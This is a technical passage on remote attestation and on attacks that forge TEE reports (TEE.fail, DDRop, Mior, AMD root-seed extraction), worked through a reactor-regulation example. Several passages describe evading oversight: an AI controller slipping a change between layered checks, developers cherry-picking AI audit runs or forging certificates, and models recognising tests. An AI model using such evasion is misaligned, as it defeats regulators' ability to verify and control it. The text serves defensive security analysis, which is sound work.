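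Birkholz and colleagues list hazardous chemical processing among the uses of attestation. In their example, dangerous equipment should accept commands only from a device that has passed attestation. At the reactor, the switch that powers the heater could apply this rule to the proof verifier's computer. But the proof verifier also receives readings from the vessel, so the certificate needs attestation of both that computer and the device that measures and signs the readings.

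### From power-on to verdict

Suppose the microcontroller starts in stages. Code in read-only memory (ROM) runs first and starts a bootloader, a small program that loads and starts the measuring program. Each stage hashes the next before handing over control, so the new code cannot interfere with its own hash.

The hashes go into a register in a security chip. The commonest chip of this kind is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which nearly every modern PC has in some form. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only "extend" it, which Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, write as

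new value = H(old value ‖ m)

where H is the hash function SHA-256 and m is the latest software hash. If the register starts at zero, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the bootloader, the measuring program and its calibration table, then

r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

The register works like the hash chain in the reactor's log and can be cleared only by a restart. If the bootloader has been altered, its hash is already in r₁ by the time it runs. To hide the change, it would need a later value that brings the register back to the expected r₃, and finding one would require breaking the hash function.

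The attestation itself can happen at any time afterwards:

1. The appraiser sends a long random number as a challenge.
2. The security chip signs the challenge together with the contents of its register.
3. The microcontroller returns this signed report with the list of hashes behind it and the manufacturer's key certificate.
4. The appraiser checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, then recomputes r₃ from the list.
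5. If the result matches, the appraiser compares each hash with its reference value and signs a verdict for the relying party.

Nothing hashes the ROM code, so the appraiser has to trust the manufacturer that it is correct. Birkholz and colleagues call such components "roots of trust". They also point out that a TPM relies on other components to collect values and send them to it. If the ROM code sent a false hash of the bootloader, the TPM would sign it.

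Gedela and Yaswanth measured 2.1 seconds to produce a signed report and about 3 seconds for a full repeat attestation on a desktop PC with a firmware TPM. That is too slow for a reading every second, but fast enough to attest the microcontroller before each five-minute heating block.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the verdict. In the "passport" model, the microcontroller collects a signed verdict and presents it to the proof verifier's computer, which accepts it until it expires. The heater can keep running through a short network failure, but a change to the software may go unnoticed until the verdict expires. In the "background-check" model, the computer forwards the evidence to the appraiser and waits for an answer. This answer is more recent, but the heater turns off whenever the regulator's server is unreachable.

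### A security chip or a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE), like the one IoT Notary uses, can also attest to the program it isolates. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never holds, and detects attempts by that software to swap in other data or replay old data. A small separate processor on the same chip hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs an attestation report containing the hash, using a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture.

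| | TPM | AMD's TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Who hashes the software | Each start-up stage hashes the next | A separate processor on the chip |
| What the report covers | Everything from power-on, and on Linux also each program file as it loads | The initial contents of one virtual machine |
| Software left to trust | The operating system and whatever else can control it | Only the software inside the virtual machine, and AMD's firmware |
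| Protection after start-up | None for the running program | The host's operator can't read its memory or change it unnoticed |

The last row matters most when the owner of the machine is a suspect. A plant administrator with full control of an ordinary computer could wait for a clean start-up and then alter the proof verifier in memory without changing the TPM's register. A TEE is designed to prevent this, but the regulator then has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys, and trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically.

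A TEE doesn't guarantee that the program will run, because the host can stop it at any time. That is tolerable at the reactor, where the heater turns off if the proof verifier sends no signal. Many TEEs also have no clock of their own, according to Birkholz and colleagues. A proof verifier inside one would have to use the host's clock to calculate the age of a reading, and an operator who slowed that clock could make old readings look new. The regulator would want a time source that the plant doesn't control.

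The two technologies suit different ends of the reactor's measurement path. A security chip is enough to record how a simple microcontroller started. The proof verifier runs on a larger computer that the plant owns, so a TEE is the better choice there.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a chip with an endorsed key signed these hashes after the appraiser sent the challenge. If the ROM code worked correctly, the device loaded exactly the software those hashes identify when it started.

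Attested software may still be wrong. Asad and colleagues observe that attestation will correctly report the hash of a program with a back door, because a hash identifies a program but does not describe its behaviour. Attestation would presumably not have exposed the flaw in Nikon's Z6 III, which was in Nikon's own code.

The program in memory may also have changed since start-up. Gedela and Yaswanth built their system to stop cheating in online games on Linux, where the suspected cheater has full control of the computer. Their server rejected all 500 test sessions in which they had replaced a program, edited the list of hashes, replayed an old report or imitated a TPM in software. Of six further attacks on a demonstration game, the system blocked the four that altered files or attestation messages. The two that wrote directly into the running game's memory succeeded, as the researchers had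 predicted, because Linux hashes a file when loading it and does not check the memory again.

The challenge proves only that the signature is new, while the signed hashes date from the last restart. A reactor instrument might run for a year without a restart and still report January's hashes in December. Restarting it before every production run would force it to hash everything again and would also clear any malware that existed only in memory.

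False inputs are beyond the reach of any report on software, so attestation does nothing about the fan and the thermocouple.

An attestation report also does not show where the instrument is. A fitter could move the whole instrument from the reactor to a vessel of warm water, and it would still pass every check. An appraiser who accepts any device that the manufacturer endorses would even accept an identical instrument from another plant. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing the keys of individual devices instead. The regulator could then accept only the chip that an inspector saw connected to the reactor, though someone would still have to make sure that nobody moves it.

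Hashes can also cause false alarms. A harmless update changes the hash as much as a malicious one does, so the regulator needs the new reference value before the plant installs the update, or the heater will stay off.

### VRASED and the assumptions of its proof

Hashing the program again at every challenge would catch changes made since start-up. But on a cheap microcontroller, malware shares a processor with the code that computes the hash. VRASED (2019) is a design for this situation with a machine-checked proof. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) said they believed it was the first formally verified attestation scheme. APEX, the design that ties a reading to the code that took it, builds on VRASED.

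The device and the appraiser share a secret key K. When a challenge c arrives, code in ROM computes

tag = HMAC(KDF(K, c), M)

where M is the contents of the memory under examination. KDF derives a one-time key from K and the challenge, and HMAC is a standard message authentication code built from a hash function. The appraiser knows what M should be, repeats the calculation and compares the tags.

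The ROM code must be able to use the key K safely even if all other software on the device is hostile. VRASED adds a small circuit that monitors seven signals from the processor and resets it at any violation. Violations include an attempt by other software to read the key and a jump into the middle of the ROM code, which might cause part of it to produce a valid tag. Interrupts are forbidden while the ROM code runs, because malware could otherwise move from memory not yet hashed to memory already hashed.

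The proof shows that the tag reflects the memory as it stood when the ROM code began, and that an attacker who controls all the ordinary software has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for contents that the memory did not hold. Verification also exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART, which relied on the processor switching off interrupts instantly. An attacker could have obtained the key during the short delay before interrupts were off.

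The proof rests on seven stated assumptions, five about the processor and two about the compiler that turns the attestation code into machine instructions.

| Concerns | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Program counter | It always holds the address of the instruction that the processor is executing |
| Memory access | The processor's signals always show the address and whether it is reading or writing |
| Direct memory access | The same holds for devices that reach memory without going through the processor |
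| Reset | It sets all registers to zero, and software can't change how it works |
| Interrupts | Every interrupt raises the interrupt signal |
| Compiler: registers | When a function returns, it has cleaned every register it used |
| Compiler: meaning | The machine code does what the verified source code does |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that the open-source version of the MSP430 microcontroller they used satisfies the first five. They had to assume the last two because no verified compiler existed for such small processors. As with APEX, they exclude physical attacks, which here include changing the ROM. For one step of the argument, they translated the guarantees of the verified HMAC code by hand from one formal language into another.

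This improves on A4 for the reactor. "The microcontroller runs the intended program" is hard to test on an instrument in use, whereas a manufacturer can test a processor's interrupt handling once for a whole product line. But the assumptions still need testing. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) examines the insecurity of provably secure designs, including VRASED, and stresses that formal methods prove the security of a model of the system.

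Interrupts are banned during attestation, but many converters raise one whenever a new value is ready, which would reset the microcontroller. The measuring program has to switch these interrupts off first, and the reactor may then miss a reading. Malware could also delete itself just before each challenge and return afterwards. APEX closes this gap for a single reading.

### Recent or deep

Larger devices have several layers of software that check one another, and the order of the checks matters. In *Principles of Layered Attestation*, Rowe (2016) proves what an attacker must do to escape detection when the lower layers are checked first.

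Suppose an instrument has three layers above its ROM. An inspector program checks a monitor, and the monitor checks the measuring program. The ROM code hashed the inspector at start-up, at 9 a.m. A challenge arrives at noon. The inspector checks the monitor one second later, and the monitor checks the measuring program one second after that. Both checks pass, even though someone has altered the measuring program.

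The monitor must have been corrupt when it made its check, or it would have reported the alteration. Either the attacker corrupted it in the one second after the inspector passed it, or it was already corrupt and the inspector passed it anyway. If it was already corrupt, the attacker must also have corrupted the inspector, which is in a deeper layer.

Rowe's general statement needs two sets. For a component t, D¹(t) contains everything that checks t, plus whatever those checkers need in order to run properly, such as an operating system. D²(t) contains the same things for the members of D¹(t). Suppose that each member of D¹(t) has itself passed a check before t's check, and that no check has found a problem. If t was nevertheless corrupt, then at least one of these is true:

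- someone corrupted a member of D¹(t) after its own check and before t's check
- someone had corrupted a member of D²(t) at some time before t's check.

Reversing the order removes most of the protection.

| Order of checks | What the attacker must corrupt besides the measuring program | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor first, then measuring program | The monitor only | The one second between the checks |
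| Monitor first, then measuring program | The monitor and the inspector | For the inspector, the three hours since start-up |
| Measuring program first, then monitor | The monitor only | Any time before noon, if the attacker restores it between the checks |

In the last row, the attacker can corrupt the monitor without time pressure, use it to report falsely on the measuring program, and put the original back before the inspector looks. Rowe thinks restoring a component under time pressure may be easier than corrupting it under time pressure.

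A person at a keyboard would struggle to exploit a one-second window between the two checks, but malware prepared in advance, or an AI controller with access to the instrument, could wait for the inspector to finish and change the monitor within milliseconds. A deadline for answering the challenge limits the window but can't stop an attacker that fast. Preventing any other code from running between the two checks would be safer, much as VRASED does while it hashes.

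The theorem also assumes that an uncorrupted checker with sound surroundings always gives the right answer. Rowe acknowledges that real checks fall short of this and calls his results the strongest that one can expect. In the attacks on the demonstration game, for example, the part of Linux that computed the hashes was uncorrupted, but it did not check the memory that changed.

The appraiser needs evidence of the order of the measurements as well as their results, and a TPM report doesn't automatically show the order. If all the layers share one register, a corrupt monitor can extend it with the values the appraiser expects from every layer, including the inspector. If each layer has its own register, the monitor can't impersonate the inspector, but the report no longer shows which layer measured first. Rowe solves this by nesting the reports. The chip signs a report on the inspector's result,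 and that report goes into the monitor's register before the monitor's own result.

Even nested reports show only the order in which the layers recorded their results. The monitor might have made its check earlier and delayed recording the result. Rowe therefore has to assume that uncorrupted components always report their latest check, and repeat their check whenever a layer below them makes a new one. He also assumes one protected register per component, but TPMs typically have 24 registers and distinguish only five groups of users.

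Evidence can also be altered on its way out of the device. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives an example in which a lower component finds that the one above it is corrupt, but relies on that corrupt component to pass the finding on. The corrupt component changes the finding, and the appraiser concludes that nothing is wrong. In the reactor's instrument, the inspector should have its result signed before the monitor can access it.

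### Evidence from a different machine

An appraiser usually connects to a device over a network, and the evidence must belong to the machine at the other end of the connection. Most encrypted connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures websites. "Attested TLS" combines TLS with attestation, often by sending the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange that establishes the encryption keys.

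SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that a connection that relies on remote attestation can lead to the wrong machine. The client checks genuine evidence from a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Sardar, Bu and colleagues give the technical account in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026). They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to test seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. The attack defeated all seven and needs no physical access.

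As a connection opens, the two ends agree on a shared secret, derive a handshake key from it, and then derive the key that encrypts the actual data. The table shows how far each method ties the evidence to these secrets.

| What the evidence includes | Shared secret | Handshake key | Data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | No | No | No |
| The client's attestation challenge | No | No | No |
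| A value from early in the handshake (the "early exporter") | Yes | No | No |
| The server's public key | No | No | No |
| Challenge and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Challenge and public key | No | No | No |
| Challenge, early exporter and public key | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the property in the last column protects the client's data, and even the researchers' own proposal fails to provide it. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never be enough by itself. They recommend attesting after the handshake, which they believe can tie the evidence to the data key.

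The attack is a relay, in which the client accepts evidence from a different machine. News reports called it a diversion, but the researchers use that name for the attacks in an earlier analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. Relays still worked in the new analysis, which started from a protocol with the diversion attacks already fixed.

The weakness affected products including Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. Its severity score in the public register of vulnerabilities is 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026 the designers of one proposed standard withdrew it. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, a company that sells products in this field, accepts the finding but objects to headlines saying that the core trust mechanism is broken. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one way of constructing a protocol, not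 the hardware or remote attestation itself. The researchers' recommendation supports this reading, since they would keep attestation but move it later in the connection.

At a plant with two identical reactors, an altered instrument on one reactor could pass attestation by relaying evidence from the clean instrument on the other. The engineers have a defence that WhatsApp's users lack. A WhatsApp user sends private messages to the server, and so needs assurance about who holds the encryption key, but the proof verifier only receives readings, which can each be signed. If the attestation report names the key that signs the readings, and the chip lets only the attested program use that key, the proof verifier can check every reading against the report, whatever route the reading took. The altered instrument could relay the clean instrument's report but could not sign readings with the clean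 instrument's key. It could also relay the clean instrument's readings, but those would identify the wrong reactor.

### Attesting an audit of an AI model

Comparing hashes works well when the appraiser can examine the software. If the program is public, the regulator can compile the source code and calculate the reference hash. But the company that built the reactor's AI controller might refuse to show anyone its code or the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A matching hash would then show only that the controller is the one the company named.

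Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes certifying a property of the secret software instead. For an AI model, the procedure would be:

1. The developer gives the weights to a public audit program running inside a TEE.
2. The audit program hashes the weights, runs its tests and has the TEE sign a report containing the hash, the test settings and the results.
3. Later, an open-source server in another TEE loads the weights, hashes them and includes the hash in its own attestation report.
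4. The appraiser checks both reports and confirms that the two hashes match.

The appraiser learns how the model scored and that the same model is now running, but never sees the weights. For ordinary software, another program in a TEE compiles the secret source code and signs a report that links the source to the compiled version.

So far this is mostly a design. Inside an Intel TEE, Imamura's prototype checks the syntax of a Python script and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then produces a valid signed report of the result. The AI case is only sketched and would need a TEE with a graphics processor. The prototype does not show what resources auditing a large model would require.

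The controller's developer could also submit a proof for audit as a private input, and a proof checker inside the TEE could check it against a published specification and list of assumptions. This could be useful for a claim about the controller's whole policy, such as that it never runs the fan while the heater is on. The reactor doesn't need it for individual heating blocks, because the proof verifier checks each one without trusting the controller.

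Tests are easier to abuse because, as Imamura warns, a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose an audit picks its test cases at random, and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the certificate from that pass would be genuine. Imamura proposes that the relying party prescribe the audit settings in advance. That doesn't prevent repeated attempts at a random test, so the regulator could also require the audit program to record each attempt in a witnessed log before starting it. The developer could still hide a result, but the regulator could see from the log that the attempt was made.

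Attestation settles the old audit worry that a developer might test one model and install another, but it can't show that the model will behave in the plant as it did in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues' concern about systems that recognise a test environment applies just as much when the test runs inside a TEE.

The developer can reuse an audit certificate for every copy of the model, and the certificate needs no challenge because it describes a finished calculation. But it depends on the TEE that produced it. If the chip's maker withdraws its endorsement of a firmware version because of a security flaw, certificates issued under that version are no longer valid, and the developer has to run the audits again. Imamura also wants a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, to house the machine. A TEE is meant to protect the audit from whoever owns the hardware, but researchers with physical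 access have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. A developer with such a key could forge a perfect score.

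## Attestation when an attacker can touch the hardware

A developer who wants to forge an audit result needs a signing key from a TEE, and may well own a machine that contains one. The reactor plant is in a similar position because it owns the computer that runs the proof verifier, controls access to the room and makes more money when the heater runs. Remote attestation is meant to let the regulator rely on this computer anyway, but server TEEs protect much better against someone who controls the software than against someone who can open the case.

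A server's hypervisor is the software that manages its virtual machines. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor in a cloud data centre typically houses the hardware too. AMD's design therefore trusts the company to house the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. That can make sense for a bank that rents a server. The cloud company would gain little by attacking one customer's machine and could lose a great deal, so the main worry is a hacked hypervisor. At the reactor, the suspect runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, and has a reason to cheat in both roles.

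The same difficulty arises in proposals to monitor AI development, where the company or country under inspection might own the entire data centre. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers using TEEs to verify agreements that restrict dangerous AI, and expects "extreme incentives" to secretly evade such agreements.

### Two guarantees that server memory lacks

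A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and exchanges them over wires on the circuit board. TEEs for servers encrypt protected data before they leave the processor. In a doctoral thesis on these systems, Wilke (2025) describes this encryption as the defence against physical attacks, since someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data, known as ciphertext. In simplified form, the processor computes

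C = E(K, a, m)

where C is the ciphertext, K a secret key, a the memory address and m the data. Nothing in the formula changes with time.

The encryption is therefore deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. Suppose the proof verifier writes each verdict, "accept" or "reject", to one address. An observer sees two different ciphertexts and can tell which is which by watching when the heater turns on. After that, the observer can read every verdict without knowing K.

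The signing key must stay secret, even though the reactor's verdicts are not secret. Some signing programs fetch entries from a table based on the digits of the private key, so an observer who can recognise the entries by their ciphertexts can work out the key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation.

Server TEEs also lack a freshness check on their memory, so the processor can decrypt what it reads but cannot detect whether it is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. If someone prevents a new entry, the old one is still there and still makes sense.

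In a hypothetical attack on the reactor, the proof verifier checks the signature and age of a new reading of 140 °C, then writes the number to memory. The attacker discards the write, so the address still holds the previous number, 120. The proof verifier calculates 120 + 2 + 15 = 137 and accepts the block, although the correct total is 157. A number that the program uses at once would normally stay inside the processor, so the attacker would first have to force it out to memory. The reading's signature would offer no protection, because the program had already checked it, and a log's rollback counter wouldn't help either, because it covers only stored data.

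Intel once sold a TEE for personal computers that varied the encryption with every write. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that it resisted attacks of this kind and that Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. According to Chuang and colleagues, the move to deterministic encryption was meant to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Size matters because a processor that kept an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block of a terabyte would need about 125 GB for the counters, far more than fits on the chip. It could store them in ordinary memory under a Merkle tree, as in the reactor's log, and keep only the root on the chip, but it might then have to check several hashes on each read.

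### Four attacks on the memory

An interposer is a small circuit fitted between a processor and its memory. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used set-ups that cost $1,000 or less, and two others needed no interposer.

| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical, plus control of the host's software | About $1,000 | Theft of an Intel signing key |
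| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under $50 | Reading and changing protected memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, misuse of Nvidia attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Forged reports on Intel TDX |
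| Root-seed extraction (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | No interposer | Forged reports for any firmware version |
| Mior (autumn 2026) | AMD EPYC 9135 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | No interposer | Reading and changing protected memory, forged reports |

SGX is Intel's TEE for individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

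WireTap only reads the memory traffic. OffSeq's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer* reports that its inventors used it to extract a signing key. Battering RAM also interferes with the traffic by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker replace the ciphertext the processor should read with old or foreign ciphertext. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that the addresses are duplicated after start-up, when the usual checks for duplicates have finished.

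Battering RAM works only with DDR4. Its inventors told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. Within a year, an interposer attack on DDR5 succeeded.

TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5 memory, though it only read the data passing between the processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues built the device from second-hand equipment and used it on an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date. With the key they extracted, they could sign any report, even one describing a program that was not running in a TEE. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running AI software without protection. Imamura's proposed audits of AI models need a TEE with a graphics processor, so a developer who could do the same might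 obtain a certificate for one model and run another.

AMD's newest servers offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. It does not stop an attacker from tapping the wires between the processor and memory, and Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

DDRop exploits the missing freshness check by discarding selected writes. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding research and assembly. Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker can then do everything else through software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

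On Intel TDX, the researchers gained control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may use. In one test, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original data. Each attempt to set debug mode had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status was unchanged afterwards.

In another test, more worrying for a regulator, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded software hash with that of an approved program. Intel's trusted firmware then issued a valid report containing the false hash. At the reactor, the plant could start an altered proof verifier that accepts every block and obtain a valid report for the approved verifier, without stealing any key. Intel offers a stronger memory mode that prevents the debug attack but not this one. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that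 DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they demonstrated forged reports only on Intel TDX.

### Two attacks on AMD without an interposer

AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version, so that a flaw in old firmware should not endanger new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works and how they defeated it on EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. In simplified form, the chip derives a secret s for each version number v by hashing downwards from a root seed:

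s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀

where s₂₅₅ is the root seed. Firmware of version 7 receives s₇. It can calculate s₆ but not s₈, just as an intruder cannot recover earlier keys in Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme. An attacker who breaks into version 7 should therefore be unable to sign as version 8.

The reports can be trusted only if the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had listed in 2021 without technical details to run their own code on the small security processor that signs the reports. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses that hold the seed against reading but not properly against writing, and they developed two ways to exploit this mistake to recover the seed. Someone with the seed can sign reports as any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released.

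AMD replied that it believed no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that was already public. This doesn't help the appraiser much, who would usually handle an old flaw by rejecting reports from old firmware, but the attacker can now write any version number into the report. An update can't prevent the attack either, because the chip's start-up code can't be changed and will still load the old firmware.

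Mior attacks newer AMD processors while SEV-SNP is starting, when the security processor fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory and what they may do with it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that a team at ETH Zurich diverted these entries to a graphics card they controlled. The security processor detected no error, but part of the real table stayed blank. This let the team read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied the software hash of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software.

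XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, calls the attack "software-only", but it requires a suitable card in the server and control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. A plant that owns the server can easily meet both requirements. The team tested only one processor model, an EPYC 9135, and considers two older generations potentially affected. AMD has issued firmware to address Mior, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the matching platform update in December. Many servers may therefore still be vulnerable.

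### One stolen key and many machines

The chain of key certificates behind a report does not show that the key is still inside its chip. Suppose the regulator accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip. Someone buys a server, extracts its key at home and signs a report containing the hash of the approved proof verifier. The plant can present that report as coming from its own computer, which doesn't need a TEE. The regulator can then no longer distinguish forgeries from its other machines' reports, even though nobody has touched those machines.

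The number of accepted chips makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing its key, independently of the others. If the regulator accepts 100,000 chips, the chance that at least one key leaks in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If the regulator accepts only the chip at the reactor, the chance of a successful attack is one in 10,000. Attackers choose which chips to attack, so the real chances are neither equal nor independent. But an attacker needs only one success and can work in private on a chip bought for the purpose.

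A physical attack does more damage when machines share secrets. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating computer holds the same master key inside a TEE. Extracting a private key from one computer was enough to obtain the master key and expose the whole network's confidential data. A company that supplies proof verifiers to fifty plants should give each its own key.

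### What the makers exclude

Intel and AMD have both said that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their TEEs' protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about attacks that map two addresses to the same memory location.

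There is a reasonable case for the makers' exclusion of physical attacks. They published it, so a careful customer could have known about it. Locks and guards can also protect a data centre without slowing its servers' memory access. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the exclusion is justified, because the attacks show that protection against physical attackers takes a different and much more expensive defence.

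The main argument against excluding physical attacks is that people use TEEs where the exclusion makes no sense. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications adopt TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars a month this way, and the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could profit without detection. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing, the industry's term for this technology, is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say the brief access that DDRop needs might be available to data centre insiders, people who handle the equipment before delivery, and authorities who can compel access by law.

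The low cost further weakens the case for excluding physical attacks, because an attack was easier to ignore when defenders believed it took $170,000 of laboratory equipment. AMD itself has not always excluded such attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a fix, which the company called an extra layer of defence, for an attack that needed physical access. Asad and colleagues add that AMD's current firmware checks for duplicate memory addresses at start-up and includes the result in its attestation report, although Battering RAM creates its duplicates after start-up.

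The position seems fair to a customer who trusts the host's building and staff. For a certificate about the machine's owner, it means that a valid report cannot by itself show that the owner did not tamper with the hardware, so the engineers need other evidence. The makers cannot use the same exclusion for Mior, because AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS and the hypervisor as untrusted.

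### Keeping the machine out of reach

The most direct response is to have the computer kept by someone who gains nothing from cheating. Imamura proposes that a neutral third party house the audit machine, and the same arrangement would suit the reactor's proof verifier. The host might be a cloud company, a university or a testing laboratory. An interposer attack would then require help from someone on the host's staff, or access to the computer before delivery. Mior and the root-seed attack would require control of the host's systems, which the plant should not have.

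With neutral hosting, the heater would turn off whenever the network failed, and a host that depends on the plant for much of its income is not very neutral. Neutral hosting also can't protect the instrument that takes the readings, because it has to stay beside the vessel. The engineers must rely on locked or tamper-sensing enclosures to protect it.

The plant could reduce the remaining risk by running one proof verifier on site and another at the neutral host, and powering the heater only if both accept the block. An attacker would then have to compromise both computers, but the heater would have more downtime. If each computer is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the heater could be off for up to 0.2% of the time.

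The regulator then needs to know that a report really came from the neutral host's machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor deals with this problem. Every current server processor with a TEE has a unique chip ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's key certificate. The process has three steps:

1. The organisation that manages the machine reads the chip ID from this signed evidence.
2. It signs a certificate naming that chip ID.
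3. The appraiser checks the attestation as usual, then confirms that the chip ID in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

The third step rejects a report relayed from someone else's server. It also rejects a forged report signed with a key stolen from another chip, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. A firmware update changes the attestation key but not the chip ID.

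AMD provides an attestation key for cloud companies, and Intel has introduced certificates of ownership, but each works only with its maker's chips. The Proof of Cloud alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members visit the machines and vote on additions, which costs more but avoids relying on a single organisation. For a single reactor, a certificate signed by the neutral host and countersigned by the regulator's inspector would probably be enough.

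TEE Anchor shows that an organisation vouches for a chip. It does not detect an interposer, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines or tamper with them before delivery. If the plant signs a certificate for a computer in its own basement, the certificate adds almost no assurance. The appraiser should also require a specific chip ID, because TEE Anchor alone does not prevent relays between two machines of the same organisation.

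### Withdrawing trust and waiting for better chips

Revocation limits the damage once someone discovers a theft or a flaw. For a firmware flaw, the appraiser can reject any report that shows a version below a set minimum. When AMD fixed an earlier fault in the routing of memory traffic, its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* listed the minimum version for each family of server processors. Rejecting old firmware works against a fault like Mior, where the attacker does not have the chip's root seed.

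A chip whose root seed has been stolen should be rejected. For EPYC Milan, the regulator's simplest option would be not to accept that processor family for new certificates. Sakurai also lets the endorsing organisation revoke its own certificate for a machine without waiting for the maker. But nobody can revoke a key before learning that it has leaked, and the DDRop tests suggest that victims may see nothing unusual. Revocation is therefore a poor defence against a patient attacker who uses a stolen key for only one plant.

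To remove the weakness itself, the processor would have to vary the ciphertext with each write and reject old data. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot add this protection to existing chips through an update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai says that waiting for hardware fixes was not realistic as of 2026. Even perfect memory protection would not have stopped Shen and Qin, who attacked the root seed inside the processor. They recommend that future chips write-protect the fuses that hold this seed.

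Buying new chips would also leave the regulator trusting the chipmaker. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance. Having to trust the chipmaker matters less for a chemical plant, whose operator is unlikely to influence Intel or AMD, than for a treaty between countries that distrust each other's chip industries.

For now, the reactor's best protection is to combine a neutral host, a single accepted chip ID and a minimum firmware version. These measures give an inspector narrower claims to investigate than "the TEE works". The certificate still depends on an assumption about physical access, which it has to state.

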